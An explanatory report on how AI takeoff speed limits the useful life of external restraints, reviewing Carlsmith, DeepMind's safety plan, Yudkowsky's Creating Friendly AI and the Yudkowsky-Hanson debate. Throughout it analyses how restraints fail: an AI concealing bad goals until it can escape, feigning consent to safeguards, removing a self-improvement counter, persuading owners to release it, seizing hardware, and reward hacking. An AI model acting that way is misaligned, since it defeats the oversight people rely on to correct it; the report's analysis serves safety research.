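# How takeoff speed determines the useful life of external restraints on AI

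## What external restraints are and how takeoff speed limits their use

An external restraint on an artificial intelligence is anything outside the system's own goals that limits what it can do. Examples include isolation from the internet, monitoring, an off switch, and enforced laws. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI vastly beyond it. Since 2001, writers on AI risk have argued over how much the value of restraints depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is fast enough, restraints may have almost no time to do any good.

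Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for AI whose goals benefit humans and continue to do so as it improves itself. Early advocates of Friendly AI thought takeoff might take hours or weeks, which was partly why they believed safety had to come from the AI's goals. Critics who expected gradual progress, including the economist Robin Hanson, replied that moderately superhuman systems would be around for years, long enough for restraints, law and repair to matter. In much of this argument, "speed" can mean several different things.

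### Restraints and goals

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives an everyday example of restraint. An employer hires a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for the work, gives him no access to the company bank account, and relies on social and legal consequences to deter him from stealing. None of these measures requires Bob to be a good person. An old friend with a spare key to the house, by contrast, could easily steal from it but doesn't want to. Goal-based safety aims to make AI like the friend, by giving it goals under which it does not want to do harm.

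How well the employer's arrangements work depends heavily on Bob's skills. Carlsmith points out that if Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without the employer knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, he would have less reason to fear the law. So every external restraint has a ceiling, the highest level of capability at which it still holds. The friend's honesty has no such ceiling, at least in principle, because a friend can become cleverer without becoming less honest.

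It is hard to give an AI system the right goals and to know whether one has succeeded. Developers mostly shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and that behaviour can differ from what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers trained an AI on a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Testing is of limited help with a very capable system, because a system with bad goals may have good reason to behave well until the test is over. Restraints are attractive because they are supposed to work even when nobody is sure what the system's goals are.

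Other authors use slightly different categories. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes "capability control" from "motivation selection". *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on the book, describes capability control as limiting the AI so that it poses no threat whatever its motivations. Carlsmith distinguishes a system's objectives, its capabilities, and its circumstances, meaning the options and incentives it faces. "External restraint" covers limits on the last two, and these two kinds of limit differ in how long they stay useful. A developer can keep a system safe by keeping it weak or narrow, but there are strong incentives to build stronger systems, and a method that works only on weak ones goes out of date as the frontier moves.

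Developers generally plan both to restrain a model externally and to shape its goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan as two lines of defence. Training should produce a model that does not pursue harmful aims, and monitoring and access control should prevent severe harm if the training fails. Under a plan like this, the practical issue is how long monitoring and access control can make up for mistakes in training.

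### Takeoff: speed, continuity and concentration

Neither the start nor the end of a takeoff is sharply defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Bostrom's endpoint, quoted in the reference post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, is intelligence vastly greater than that of all contemporary humanity combined. This bar is much higher, so the same events could count as a completed takeoff under the first definition and an unfinished one under the second.

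Takeoff also refers to change in the AI itself, as distinct from the upheaval AI may cause. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, stresses that takeoff speed is the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, and that the world around them may change at a different rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), likewise treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of social transformation as separate disagreements. Capability is what matters for restraints, because a restraint can fail against a system in a laboratory before the economy outside has changed at all.

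In the plain sense, takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. A hard takeoff, or "foom", lasts minutes to weeks, and a slow takeoff lasts years. Sarma gives the usual reason this matters, which is that a takeoff of months or years may leave people a chance to step in if the first systems have serious flaws. Writers use the labels differently, however. Bostrom reserves "slow" for decades or centuries and would call a takeoff of several years "moderate", while Paul Christiano defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records the view that the amount of work needed to make the systems safe is a better measure than calendar time, though harder to estimate. This view has some merit, because far more can be done in three months if thousands of people and machines are working on the problem.

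Continuity concerns the size of the steps from one system to the next. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier pace occur in one advance. A continuous takeoff has no such large steps, but it can still be very fast. Shah and colleagues separate continuity from speed. They assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but they assume nothing about how quickly this happens in calendar time, because AI that does research could make all of those inputs grow faster. They can accept some jumps if these are not too large, frequent or general. A sudden gain in one narrow skill may do little harm if the system still lacks the other skills it would need to carry out a complex plan.

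Jumps in capability matter apart from speed, mostly because they make earlier evidence less reliable. The post *takes on takeoff* observes that safety methods that work before a jump may stop working after it, and that earlier research may not carry over. A good record with earlier systems may also falsely reassure people. If progress is fast but smooth, a restraint can show early signs of failing on a system only slightly too strong for it. After a big enough jump, the first sign may be a complete failure.

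The remaining property is concentration, meaning whether one project or one AI gets far ahead of everyone else. It affects who can do the restraining. If many groups have comparable systems, courts, rival firms and other AIs can all push back against one that misbehaves. A project with an enormous lead has only the restraints it chose for itself, and an AI with such a lead may have none. Carlsmith notes that the success of a bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own ability, so the restraint ceiling depends partly on the system's surroundings.

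Writers often conflate the three. The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has a column for discontinuity, but its heading defines the word as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, which mixes a jump with a lead. The table's rows still show that one project can dominate without a discontinuity. Yudkowsky's scenario has both, and Christiano's has neither. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's has a dominant project but no discontinuity, since a small lead can grow into a large one without a sudden jump. Hanson's view is also easy to misread. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Hanson denied that one project would pull far ahead. He thought machine intelligence could have the world economy doubling in a matter of months, so the common label "slow takeoff" is misleading.

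### The useful window

A restraint is worthwhile only if the system it restrains can do valuable work, which sets a lower bound on the system's capability. The upper bound is the restraint ceiling, the level of capability above which the system can defeat the restraint. The useful window is the time AI spends between these two levels.

Carlsmith's later essay *AI for AI safety* describes a more demanding version, which it calls the "sweet spot". The lower bound is AI capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with dangerous AI, and the upper bound is the point at which AI could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place. The essay gives two ways the sweet spot might fail to help. It might not exist, because any AI able to help that much could already take over, or frontier AI might pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Takeoff speed doesn't affect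 the first problem, since even a century-long takeoff would not create a sweet spot if the upper bound lies below the lower one.

When the bounds are in the right order, a little arithmetic shows what speed does. Suppose capability doubles at regular intervals. To climb from the lower bound to the upper bound it must double as many times as it takes to turn the one number into the other, and that count is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. So:

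window = log₂(upper bound / lower bound) × doubling time

The formula is this report's own simplification, meant to show which quantities matter and how much. If a restraint holds until capability reaches eight times the level at which the work becomes worth having, the window spans three doublings. It lasts 3 years if capability doubles every 12 months, 3 months if it doubles every month, and 3 days if it doubles every day.

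Doubling the ceiling adds only one doubling time to the window, which is a year in the first case and a day in the last. To get the full 3 years back at a one-month doubling time, the band would have to span 36 doublings, a factor of about 69 billion. So if takeoff is hard, somewhat better restraints add very little time, which is the strongest support the arithmetic gives Yudkowsky's side. If doubling takes about a year, the same arithmetic supports the critics, because even a modest improvement in a restraint adds a meaningful amount of time.

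Averages can mislead badly here because AI arrives as a series of separate systems. Suppose a new system appears every ten years and is ten times as capable as the last. Capability then doubles about every three years on average, and the formula gives a window of nine years. But if one system is at 0.9 times the lower bound, just short of usefulness, the next is at 9 times the lower bound, above the ceiling of 8 times. The restraint holds a system that is not worth using for a decade, then fails the day a useful one arrives, so there is no window. A jump smaller than the band between the lower bound and the ceiling can never skip all of it, but a larger jump will if it starts close enough below, however long the wait between systems.

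### What the formula assumes

This toy model assumes that a single number measures capability. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls this a reasonable oversimplification, as long as people remember that the model is a toy. Real systems have uneven skills. The lower bound might depend on skill at research and the ceiling on skill at hacking, and these need not rise together. A system that is brilliant at research but poor at hacking could stay useful and contained for a long time. If it were instead brilliant at hacking and poor at research, the restraint would fail before the system had done anything useful, even in a slow takeoff.

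Steady growth is another assumption, and past trends give it some support, at least for the inputs. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". If capability rose in proportion, which is far from certain, it would double about every 3.6 months, and an eightfold band would last about 11 months. They also note that each further step in capability may require exponentially more compute, in which case capability would grow linearly and a wide band would last far longer.

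Growth might instead speed up as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. The three doublings then take 12, 6 and 3 months, so the window shrinks from 36 months to 21. Doubling the ceiling would add only six weeks, and in theory infinitely many further doublings would be over by month 24, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any finite system frictions would slow growth well before it became infinite, but nobody knows at what point they would do so in AI research.

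The formula also holds the ceiling fixed, but people can raise it while the window is open, perhaps with help from the restrained systems. The ceiling can also fall, for instance when a company in a hurry loosens its own rules. How well human abilities keep up with AI matters too. A comment on the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that if humans learn from AI and use it as it improves, the speed of progress in calendar time may matter less than the size of the biggest single jumps.

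An argument that restraints are useless, or that they are sufficient, may therefore depend on the doubling time, on a leap across the band, or on a claim about the bounds themselves that would hold at any speed. Authors do not always make clear which they mean. For each case from 2001 onwards, the question is whether its conclusion about restraints follows from speed, from jumps, or from something else.

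## Creating Friendly AI (2001): why restraints were set aside

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length text on how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code. The text is mainly about the design of goals. It discusses external restraints in passing, usually as something a designer should not depend on.

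Yudkowsky was writing about a "seed AI", one that can read and improve its own source code, with each improvement helping it find the next. Such a system might come to far exceed human ability, so he ruled that a Friendly AI design may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He granted that such solutions "might function very well in the short term" but thought they would fail completely in the long term. He also advised designers to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force.

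No external restraint could satisfy this rule, because every restraint has a ceiling. How much this matters in practice depends on how long the short term is, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. It would be a few hours at most in a takeoff of a few hours, but could be several years in a takeoff of ten years, long enough to get a great deal of work out of a restrained system.

### Caution for forecasters and caution for engineers

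Yudkowsky called his assumptions "conservative" and explained the word with the example of a toll bridge. To be conservative, someone forecasting the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted designers of Friendly AI to think like the engineer. He compared the two kinds of caution in a table, roughly as follows.

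| | A cautious forecaster assumes | A cautious designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | It is slow and needs human help or work in the real world | It is fast and self-directed, with no human input to count on |
| Starting point | Takeoff needs nearly human-level intelligence | Takeoff can begin in a system without general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
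| Strain on the goals | Goals must survive minor changes in the AI's mind | Goals must survive drastic changes in the AI's mind |
| Power | The AI must cooperate with humans to succeed | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and need not cooperate |
| Errors | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version to pass human level must have no unrecoverable errors |

The rows on self-improvement and takeoff are about speed. The row on power is about its concentration, since it assumes an AI that no outside force can balance. The starting point matters because, if a fairly stupid program can take off, it might go straight from useless to uncontrollable, and then nobody would ever have a restrained system worth using.

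The row on errors is the only one that mentions a restraint, and it mostly follows from the others. Pulling the plug works if people notice the trouble in time and the AI can't yet stop them. A hard takeoff leaves too little time to notice, and an AI with its own nanotechnology could stop them even in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky's slogan for the designer in this row is "Get it right the first time", but he expected programmers to make many mistakes and wanted goals that would lead the AI to find and correct those mistakes itself.

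Engineering caution is a good reason to make an AI's goals robust, but a much weaker reason to leave out restraints. A bridge that can carry tanks can carry minivans, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and goals that survive a takeoff of hours should survive one of years. An engineer who designs a bridge for heavy trucks can still post a weight limit. Yudkowsky's cautious assumptions also include programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors, and a designer who takes that seriously has to plan for an AI with the wrong goals, which is the case restraints are for. He did warn that a designer can make so many pessimistic assumptions that the problem becomes impossible.

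Yudkowsky thought an ultrarapid hard takeoff was both the worst case and "actually the most likely scenario", with a single self-improving AI reaching something close to absolute physical power. He also argued from the stakes, and this argument would hold even if he was wrong about the odds. A few million lives depend on an AI that runs traffic lights, and billions depend on a superintelligence. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence should therefore matter as much as the certainty of a traffic-light AI. He didn't accept the arithmetic literally, but he thought the general point was sound.

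Critics who showed that a hard takeoff was unlikely would have removed one of the two reasons *Creating Friendly AI* gives for designing for one, but they would still have had to address the other, the stakes. The comparison with traffic lights doesn't help much in choosing between hard and slow takeoffs, though, because a slow takeoff could also end with a superintelligence, and billions of lives would be at stake in both.

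### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky called the habit of treating an AI as a potential rebel that its makers must keep down the "adversarial attitude". He thought people carried it over from dealing with other people, and that films about robot uprisings had made it worse. In his view, humans resent orders and abuse power because evolution gave them those tendencies, and an AI would not have them unless something had put them there. He wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", so programmers who pile up safeguards are preparing for events that would come long after the real mistake.

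*Creating Friendly AI* also makes a more technical argument about restraints inside a system that can edit itself. Suppose programmers replace an AI's fast sorting method with a slow one and delete its memory of the fast one. The AI will eventually reinvent the fast method, because sorting quickly serves its goals. Programmers might also add code that makes the AI believe the sky is green whatever its sensors report. A young AI will go along with this, but once it can examine its own beliefs, it will notice the anomaly and correct it without hostility, much as a programmer fixes a bug.

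An imposed prohibition has the same weakness as the green sky. It lasts only until the AI understands its own design well enough to notice a part that serves none of its goals. Programmers could add a second prohibition to protect the first, and a third to protect the second, but then every gain in the AI's intelligence threatens the whole arrangement, which gives them good reason to keep the AI stupid. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

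Neither of these arguments depends on takeoff speed. The AI discards the rule once it can see through it, whether that takes an afternoon or ten years. Speed does change how long the AI stays young, and Yudkowsky was willing to tolerate temporary measures during that stage, as long as the AI would eventually see the point of them.

The claim that "you've already lost" depends heavily on takeoff speed. If an AI's goals go wrong while it is still far too weak to escape its restraints, people can switch it off, find the fault and try again. They have lost only if the AI becomes able to escape before they notice the fault, or if it hides the fault until then. In a takeoff of hours, people are very likely to notice too late. In a takeoff of years, the main danger is concealment, and Yudkowsky thought a cautious designer should expect an AI to succeed in hiding its thinking if it tried.

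Although Yudkowsky was hostile to coercion, he thought programmers should install safeguards with the AI's consent, and he expected a Friendly AI to give it. Such an AI would probably agree that a different, untested AI needs safeguards, and if it has no bias in its own favour, it should conclude the same about itself. A safeguard that slightly hampers a Friendly AI but greatly hampers an unfriendly one is worth having if there is a real chance that something will go wrong, and the AI can work that out as well as its programmers can. It can also help design safeguards that a corrupted later version of itself could not defeat.

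This idea is attractive for an AI that starts out Friendly and might drift, but it helps much less if the AI was never Friendly. Such an AI might refuse consent, or pretend to consent while looking for a way round the safeguard. Developers who use restraints as a second line of defence, as Google DeepMind plans to, want them to work in exactly this case.

### Controlled ascent: a restraint on the takeoff itself

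The most concrete safeguard in *Creating Friendly AI* is a brake on self-improvement. Yudkowsky worried that a takeoff might begin while the work on the AI's goals was half finished, because the point at which takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it can rewrite its own code, not on how good its goals are. He proposed that the AI should then slow down until the programmers had caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent".

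In a primitive system, the brake is a counter that goes up by one every time the program improves itself, for instance by tuning a setting or finding a better rule of thumb. Yudkowsky imagined a system that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. Automatic learning might still produce some improvements after that, so the system saves its state and shuts down if the count reaches 51,000. He also suggested an early alert at 10,000. He wrote that the counter has to check after every improvement because "a lot can happen in an hour".

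He gave no growth curve for an actual takeoff, but it is easy to try one. If the system starts at r improvements an hour and the rate doubles every T hours, then after t hours it has made

total = (r × T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

improvements. A normal rate of 1,000 a day makes r about 42. If the rate doubles every hour, the early alert goes out after about seven and a half hours and the pause comes after about 10. If the pause fails to hold, the system gets through the last 1,000 improvements before shutdown in under two minutes. If the rate doubles every minute, the pause comes after about 16 minutes and the last 1,000 improvements take under two seconds.

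In both cases the last 1,000 improvements take about 3 per cent of one doubling time, which is long enough for a computer that checks every step, but people respond more slowly. With hourly doubling, they have more than two hours between the early alert and the pause, so someone could probably get to the office. With doubling every minute, they have a little over two minutes, so the automatic pause would have to hold on its own until they arrived. Yudkowsky's remark about the hour is, if anything, an understatement at that speed, because an hour's delay would multiply the rate by about a billion billion unless the hardware reached its limit first.

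Controlled ascent tries to extend the useful window by lengthening the doubling time, rather than by raising the restraint ceiling as a wall or lock does. In a hard takeoff, better walls add very little time, as the arithmetic of the window showed, but a pause that held would add as much time as it lasted. If controlled ascent works at all, it is therefore one of the few restraints that become more valuable as takeoff gets faster.

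In a slow takeoff, the same settings would do rather little. If the rate doubled once a month, the system would not reach 50,000 improvements in a day until the sixth month, and by then it would have made about two million improvements without triggering the pause. Yudkowsky described a variant that counts the improvements made since a programmer last reviewed and approved the system. This suits gradual growth somewhat better because it gives programmers a reason to keep checking, though with daily approvals the same growth would continue without a pause for just as long.

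Yudkowsky acknowledged that a counter would miss a takeoff driven by better improvements instead of more of them, or an AI that reaches general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. It therefore guards against fast growth in many small steps but does little about a sudden jump. He still thought it offered 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort, and recommended it for every self-improving system, including those whose makers were not considering general intelligence.

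The brake also works only on an AI too simple to notice that something has switched off its self-improvement. A slightly smarter one might remove the counter, thinking it was a bug. For a more mature AI, Yudkowsky therefore wanted the pause to be one of the AI's own goals, justified by the risk that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it unfriendly. For systems in between, he combined the two approaches. The AI would aim to pause at 50,000 and to shut down at 51,000, and if it did neither, an emergency stop outside its goals would shut it down at 51,050.

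Those last 50 improvements are a small concession to external restraint. Yudkowsky defended the emergency stop by arguing that the AI would later agree that its younger self had needed one. But he thought a permanent delay, or a string of short ones that the AI came to see as loss of nerve, would be "probably impossible to justify" to any sensible goal system. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" for as long as a delay lasted.

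### If takeoff were slow

The rule against relying on limited intelligence would still apply in a slow takeoff, because an AI that keeps improving eventually passes any fixed limit. But restraints would be worth a designer's time. If the short term lasts for years, restraints that work very well in the short term can keep people safe while they study real systems and correct their mistakes.

How much a restrained AI could do depends on how intelligent it can become before the restraints fail, and Yudkowsky set that limit low. He wrote that an imposed error may persist in a young AI but not in one of human-level intelligence. If a restrained AI's work becomes valuable only at about human level, then by his account prohibitions written into its code fail just as they start to be needed, and they have no useful life at any takeoff speed.

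However, the argument is much narrower than the conclusion. It covers only features that the AI can inspect and edit, because Yudkowsky was imagining a program that could read and change all of its own source code. It does not cover restraints outside that code, such as a court or an off switch in another building. A model whose goals come from training also has no obvious line of code to delete, although it might get a similar opportunity if it helped to build its successor.

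*Creating Friendly AI* offers little more than assertion about restraints that are physically out of the AI's reach. Yudkowsky asked readers to accept that an unfriendly AI of more than human intelligence is probably a total loss for humanity, even if its makers lock it in a basement with no internet connection and only a text terminal. In a list of film clichés about AI, he marked as "actually fairly realistic" the idea that a newborn AI could take over the world's computer networks in five minutes. He also thought that a step to slightly above human intelligence would be as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If these claims about ability are right, isolation fails early even in a slow takeoff, but the text gives a sceptic little reason to believe them.

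He objected to legal restraints on other grounds. He thought regulators would probably favour unworkable theories of Friendly AI, and a ban would hand the lead to countries or groups that ignored it. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide halt to AI should try getting rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test case. These political arguments apply whether takeoff lasts a week or a generation. Only one of his objections involved takeoff speed. He expected a ban to slow AI research more than it slowed computer hardware, so any later takeoff would have more computing power and would go faster.

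Later texts from the same institute also give a mixture of reasons. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that the first AI with humanlike skill at AI research might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. Its case for Friendly AI rests instead on the claim that an AI with good goals would refuse to change them for bad ones, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The task is therefore to find an AI that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to add a "conscience module" that holds it back against its preferences.

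*Creating Friendly AI* also points out that a self-improving AI may have to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophe. Even if each change independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. That figure is the same whether the changes take an hour or ten years. Over ten years, however, people could check some of the changes and reverse the bad ones, so safety depends more on the AI's goals alone when the changes happen quickly.

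Speed plays almost no part in MIRI's 2011 *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. It gives three reasons why keeping a superintelligence in a box is unlikely to work for long. The AI would be more useful with internet access, so its owners would be tempted to let it out. It would be extremely persuasive. And other groups would be "only weeks or decades away" from building their own, with no guarantee that all of them would be as careful. MIRI also argues that rules placed on top of the AI's goals fail because they pit human design skills against a superintelligence.

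A slow takeoff would, if anything, make the temptation and the rival projects worse. An owner who has to resist temptation for ten years is more likely to give in than one who has to resist it for a week, and competitors have far longer to catch up. People therefore have more time both to use a restraint and to undermine it. However, MIRI's question was about a superintelligence, which by assumption is too capable for most restraints to hold. A critic who expects years of moderately superhuman systems could accept MIRI's whole answer and still want boxes for those years.

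Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, come closest to separating the two issues. They discuss a proposal to give an AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control, and say this may be "the only lasting solution". The word "lasting" leaves room for temporary solutions. They also mention that several AIs might improve at about the same time and compete for resources for years or decades, which is nearer to what the gradualists expected. Muehlhauser and Helm say the results could be even harder to predict, and leave that case out for lack of space.

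## Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump in capability, 2008 to 2013

*Creating Friendly AI* mostly assumed a hard takeoff. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, part of a debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons for expecting one. Thousands of blog readers followed the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky reworked the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

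Yudkowsky concluded that AI would not stay near human level for long. If he was right, a restraint that works only on AI up to about human level would be useful only very briefly, or not at all. Some of his reasons concern speed and others concern jumps, and the two kinds have different consequences for restraints.

### Reinvested gains

The main reason was recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky wrote as a growth equation. Let y be an AI's capability and t the time. If engineers of fixed ability improve the AI at a steady rate m, then y = mt, and capability rises in a straight line. If the AI does the work itself, and does it better as it becomes more capable, the rate of improvement is proportional to y:

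dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1

It is the difference between spending the interest on a bond and using it to buy more bonds.

Some loops of this kind are too weak to matter. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a friend with a salary of $100,000 who buys a bond paying $500 a year and believes this is the power of compounding. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there, because the friend never uses the extra $500 to buy another bond. Yudkowsky suggested testing a loop's strength by adding a windfall and seeing how much growth speeds up. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, chips might double every 17 months instead of every 18. That would make the loop weak, even though the engineers use computers to design computers. But if the engineers were software running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would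 let them work 64 times as fast.

Yudkowsky imagined engineers who run on the chips they design, so each faster chip also speeds up their work. If chip speed doubles after every 18 months of work as the engineers experience it, the doublings take 18, 9 and then 4.5 calendar months, and speed in theory becomes infinite after 36. This hyperbolic growth is steeper than compound interest. If progress stalled for ten years of the engineers' time while they were running 64 times as fast as humans, everyone else would wait only about eight weeks. Yudkowsky said that this was not a realistic forecast. He also conceded in the comments that reinvestment makes growth slower than before if the returns are poor enough. Hanson objected that the model left out too much.

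Yudkowsky had a good answer to people who expected the trend in chips to continue unchanged. Human engineers working at a constant speed had produced that trend, so he argued that faster engineers should beat it. For the trend to hold, chips would have to become harder to design just as AIs began designing them, which would be a remarkable coincidence. This makes it likely that progress speeds up once AI does the research, but it doesn't show by how much. A fall in the doubling time from 18 months to 9 would be consistent with the argument and would still leave people years to work with restrained systems.

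All of this is about speed. The curve may become very steep, but it has no gaps.

### Insights and windfalls

Yudkowsky expected capability to jump, rather than rise smoothly, when an AI came to understand AI theory as human researchers do. By this he meant that the AI could rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just edit its own code. He expected this ability to appear at around human level, and the fastest part of the takeoff to begin there.

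A sudden gain in computing power could also cause a jump. Yudkowsky described an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself will take another fifty years. It then gains far more hardware, perhaps by renting it or breaking into other people's computers. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only 10 times as fast, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement also has more effect because it runs on the larger machine, and this might be enough to make the AI's slow self-improvement self-sustaining.

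A third possibility was an overhang. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use the processors well for thinking. Anyone who learned how might release a lot of unused ability at once. Chess gives a small example of what better methods can do. Yudkowsky noted that the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue, on about a fifth of the computing power. However, programmers took roughly a decade to make that gain, so an overhang need not be used up all at once.

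These arguments for a sudden jump would apply even if AI had improved slowly for the previous fifty years. People have some influence over windfalls, however, because how much hardware an AI can reach depends on its circumstances. Restricting its access to computing power could therefore prevent one of these jumps as well as limit the damage from it.

A day after setting out these ideas, Yudkowsky listed the paths he thought possible. In one fairly smooth path, programmers with partial insight might push an AI up to average human ability while the AI contributed little to its own improvement. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. He did rule out the same AI continuing smoothly past the level of a very smart human and becoming mildly superhuman without an intelligence explosion. So even by his account, restrained AI might exist for years, as long as it was no better than an average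 person. His argument doesn't settle whether such a system would be worth having, and so whether it would meet the lower bound of the useful window.

### The keyhole

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that self-improvement should either peter out quickly or explode. A takeoff on a human timescale would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he compared this to flying through a keyhole.

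Yudkowsky's 2013 version of the argument uses a multiplication factor borrowed from nuclear physics, which for AI is roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If the factor is well below one, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of that, about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If the factor is slightly above one, the result is "combustion", in which AIs gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If the factor is well above one, the result is an explosion, in which an AI rewrites its software and acquires more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

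The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how narrow the middle region can be. Each neutron led to 1.0006 more on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that came out immediately had been enough on their own to reach a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

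But Fermi kept the reaction in the narrow region deliberately. He had calculated where it lay, and had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out a few inches at a time. A small target is much easier to hit by aiming than by chance. Yudkowsky, who said that he was not arguing by analogy, pointed out that nobody understands AI improvement as well as Fermi understood neutrons, and that an AI, unlike uranium, might resist control. Those are serious worries about whether people could control the rate of self-improvement, but they are separate from the claim that a slow takeoff is improbable in itself. The worry about resistance also applies only once the AI is capable enough to resist.

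A commenter on the original post raised the simpler objection that m can take any value. Under dy/dt = my, capability doubles every 0.693/m years. If m is 0.05 per year, capability doubles about every 14 years and takes about 42 years to rise eightfold. If m is 0.7, it doubles roughly every year, and if m is 50, it doubles about every five days. All three curves keep growing exponentially, and no value of m separates fast growth from slow. So the equation Yudkowsky used to introduce self-improvement allows a takeoff of any length.

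Yudkowsky explained the keyhole further in replies to other commenters. In a comparison quoted on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he said that most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for humans, and that most possible speeds of self-improvement are likewise far too fast or too slow to look gradual to us. A week later he estimated that an AI running on two-gigahertz processors would probably take off in either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations (less than a week) or more than 10^19 (more than a century), because the range between them is narrow.

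He called this a naive version of the argument, and its result depends heavily on the range of timescales considered possible. The range from a week to a century covers about 6 per cent of a logarithmic scale that runs from the Planck time, which is far shorter than any computer operation, to the age of the universe. If the scale starts at one second, the figure is about 21 per cent. There are also reasons to expect AI to keep roughly to human timescales at first. The commenter Phil_Goetz6 pointed out that humans would do all the early work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and that it would rely on the human economy for parts even after that.

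Phil_Goetz6 also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for writing that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff while claiming that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. The reply is fair in principle, but astronomers calculate the keyhole's size from well-tested laws and a measured orbit, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. Phil_Goetz6 wanted equations with specific numbers that included the negative feedback that might slow growth.

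In 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky applied the idea to capability instead of growth rates. He wrote that AI had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". If the human range is narrow, AI will cross it quickly even at a moderate pace. But the useful window could cover a much wider range of capability than the gap between a good human and the best one.

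### Where the ceiling falls on the curve

The keyhole claim is easier to test with a slightly more general equation:

dy/dt = k·y^a

Here k sets the pace, and a describes the returns on reinvestment. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is more than 1, doubling the AI's capability more than doubles its rate of improvement, and growth is hyperbolic. If a is between 0 and 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. With k = 0.7 per year and y starting at 1, three successive eightfold increases in y take the following times.

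| Rise in capability | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 8 | 5.2 years | 3.0 years | 1.85 years |
| From 8 to 64 | 14.8 years | 3.0 years | 0.65 years |
| From 64 to 512 | 41.8 years | 3.0 years | 0.23 years |

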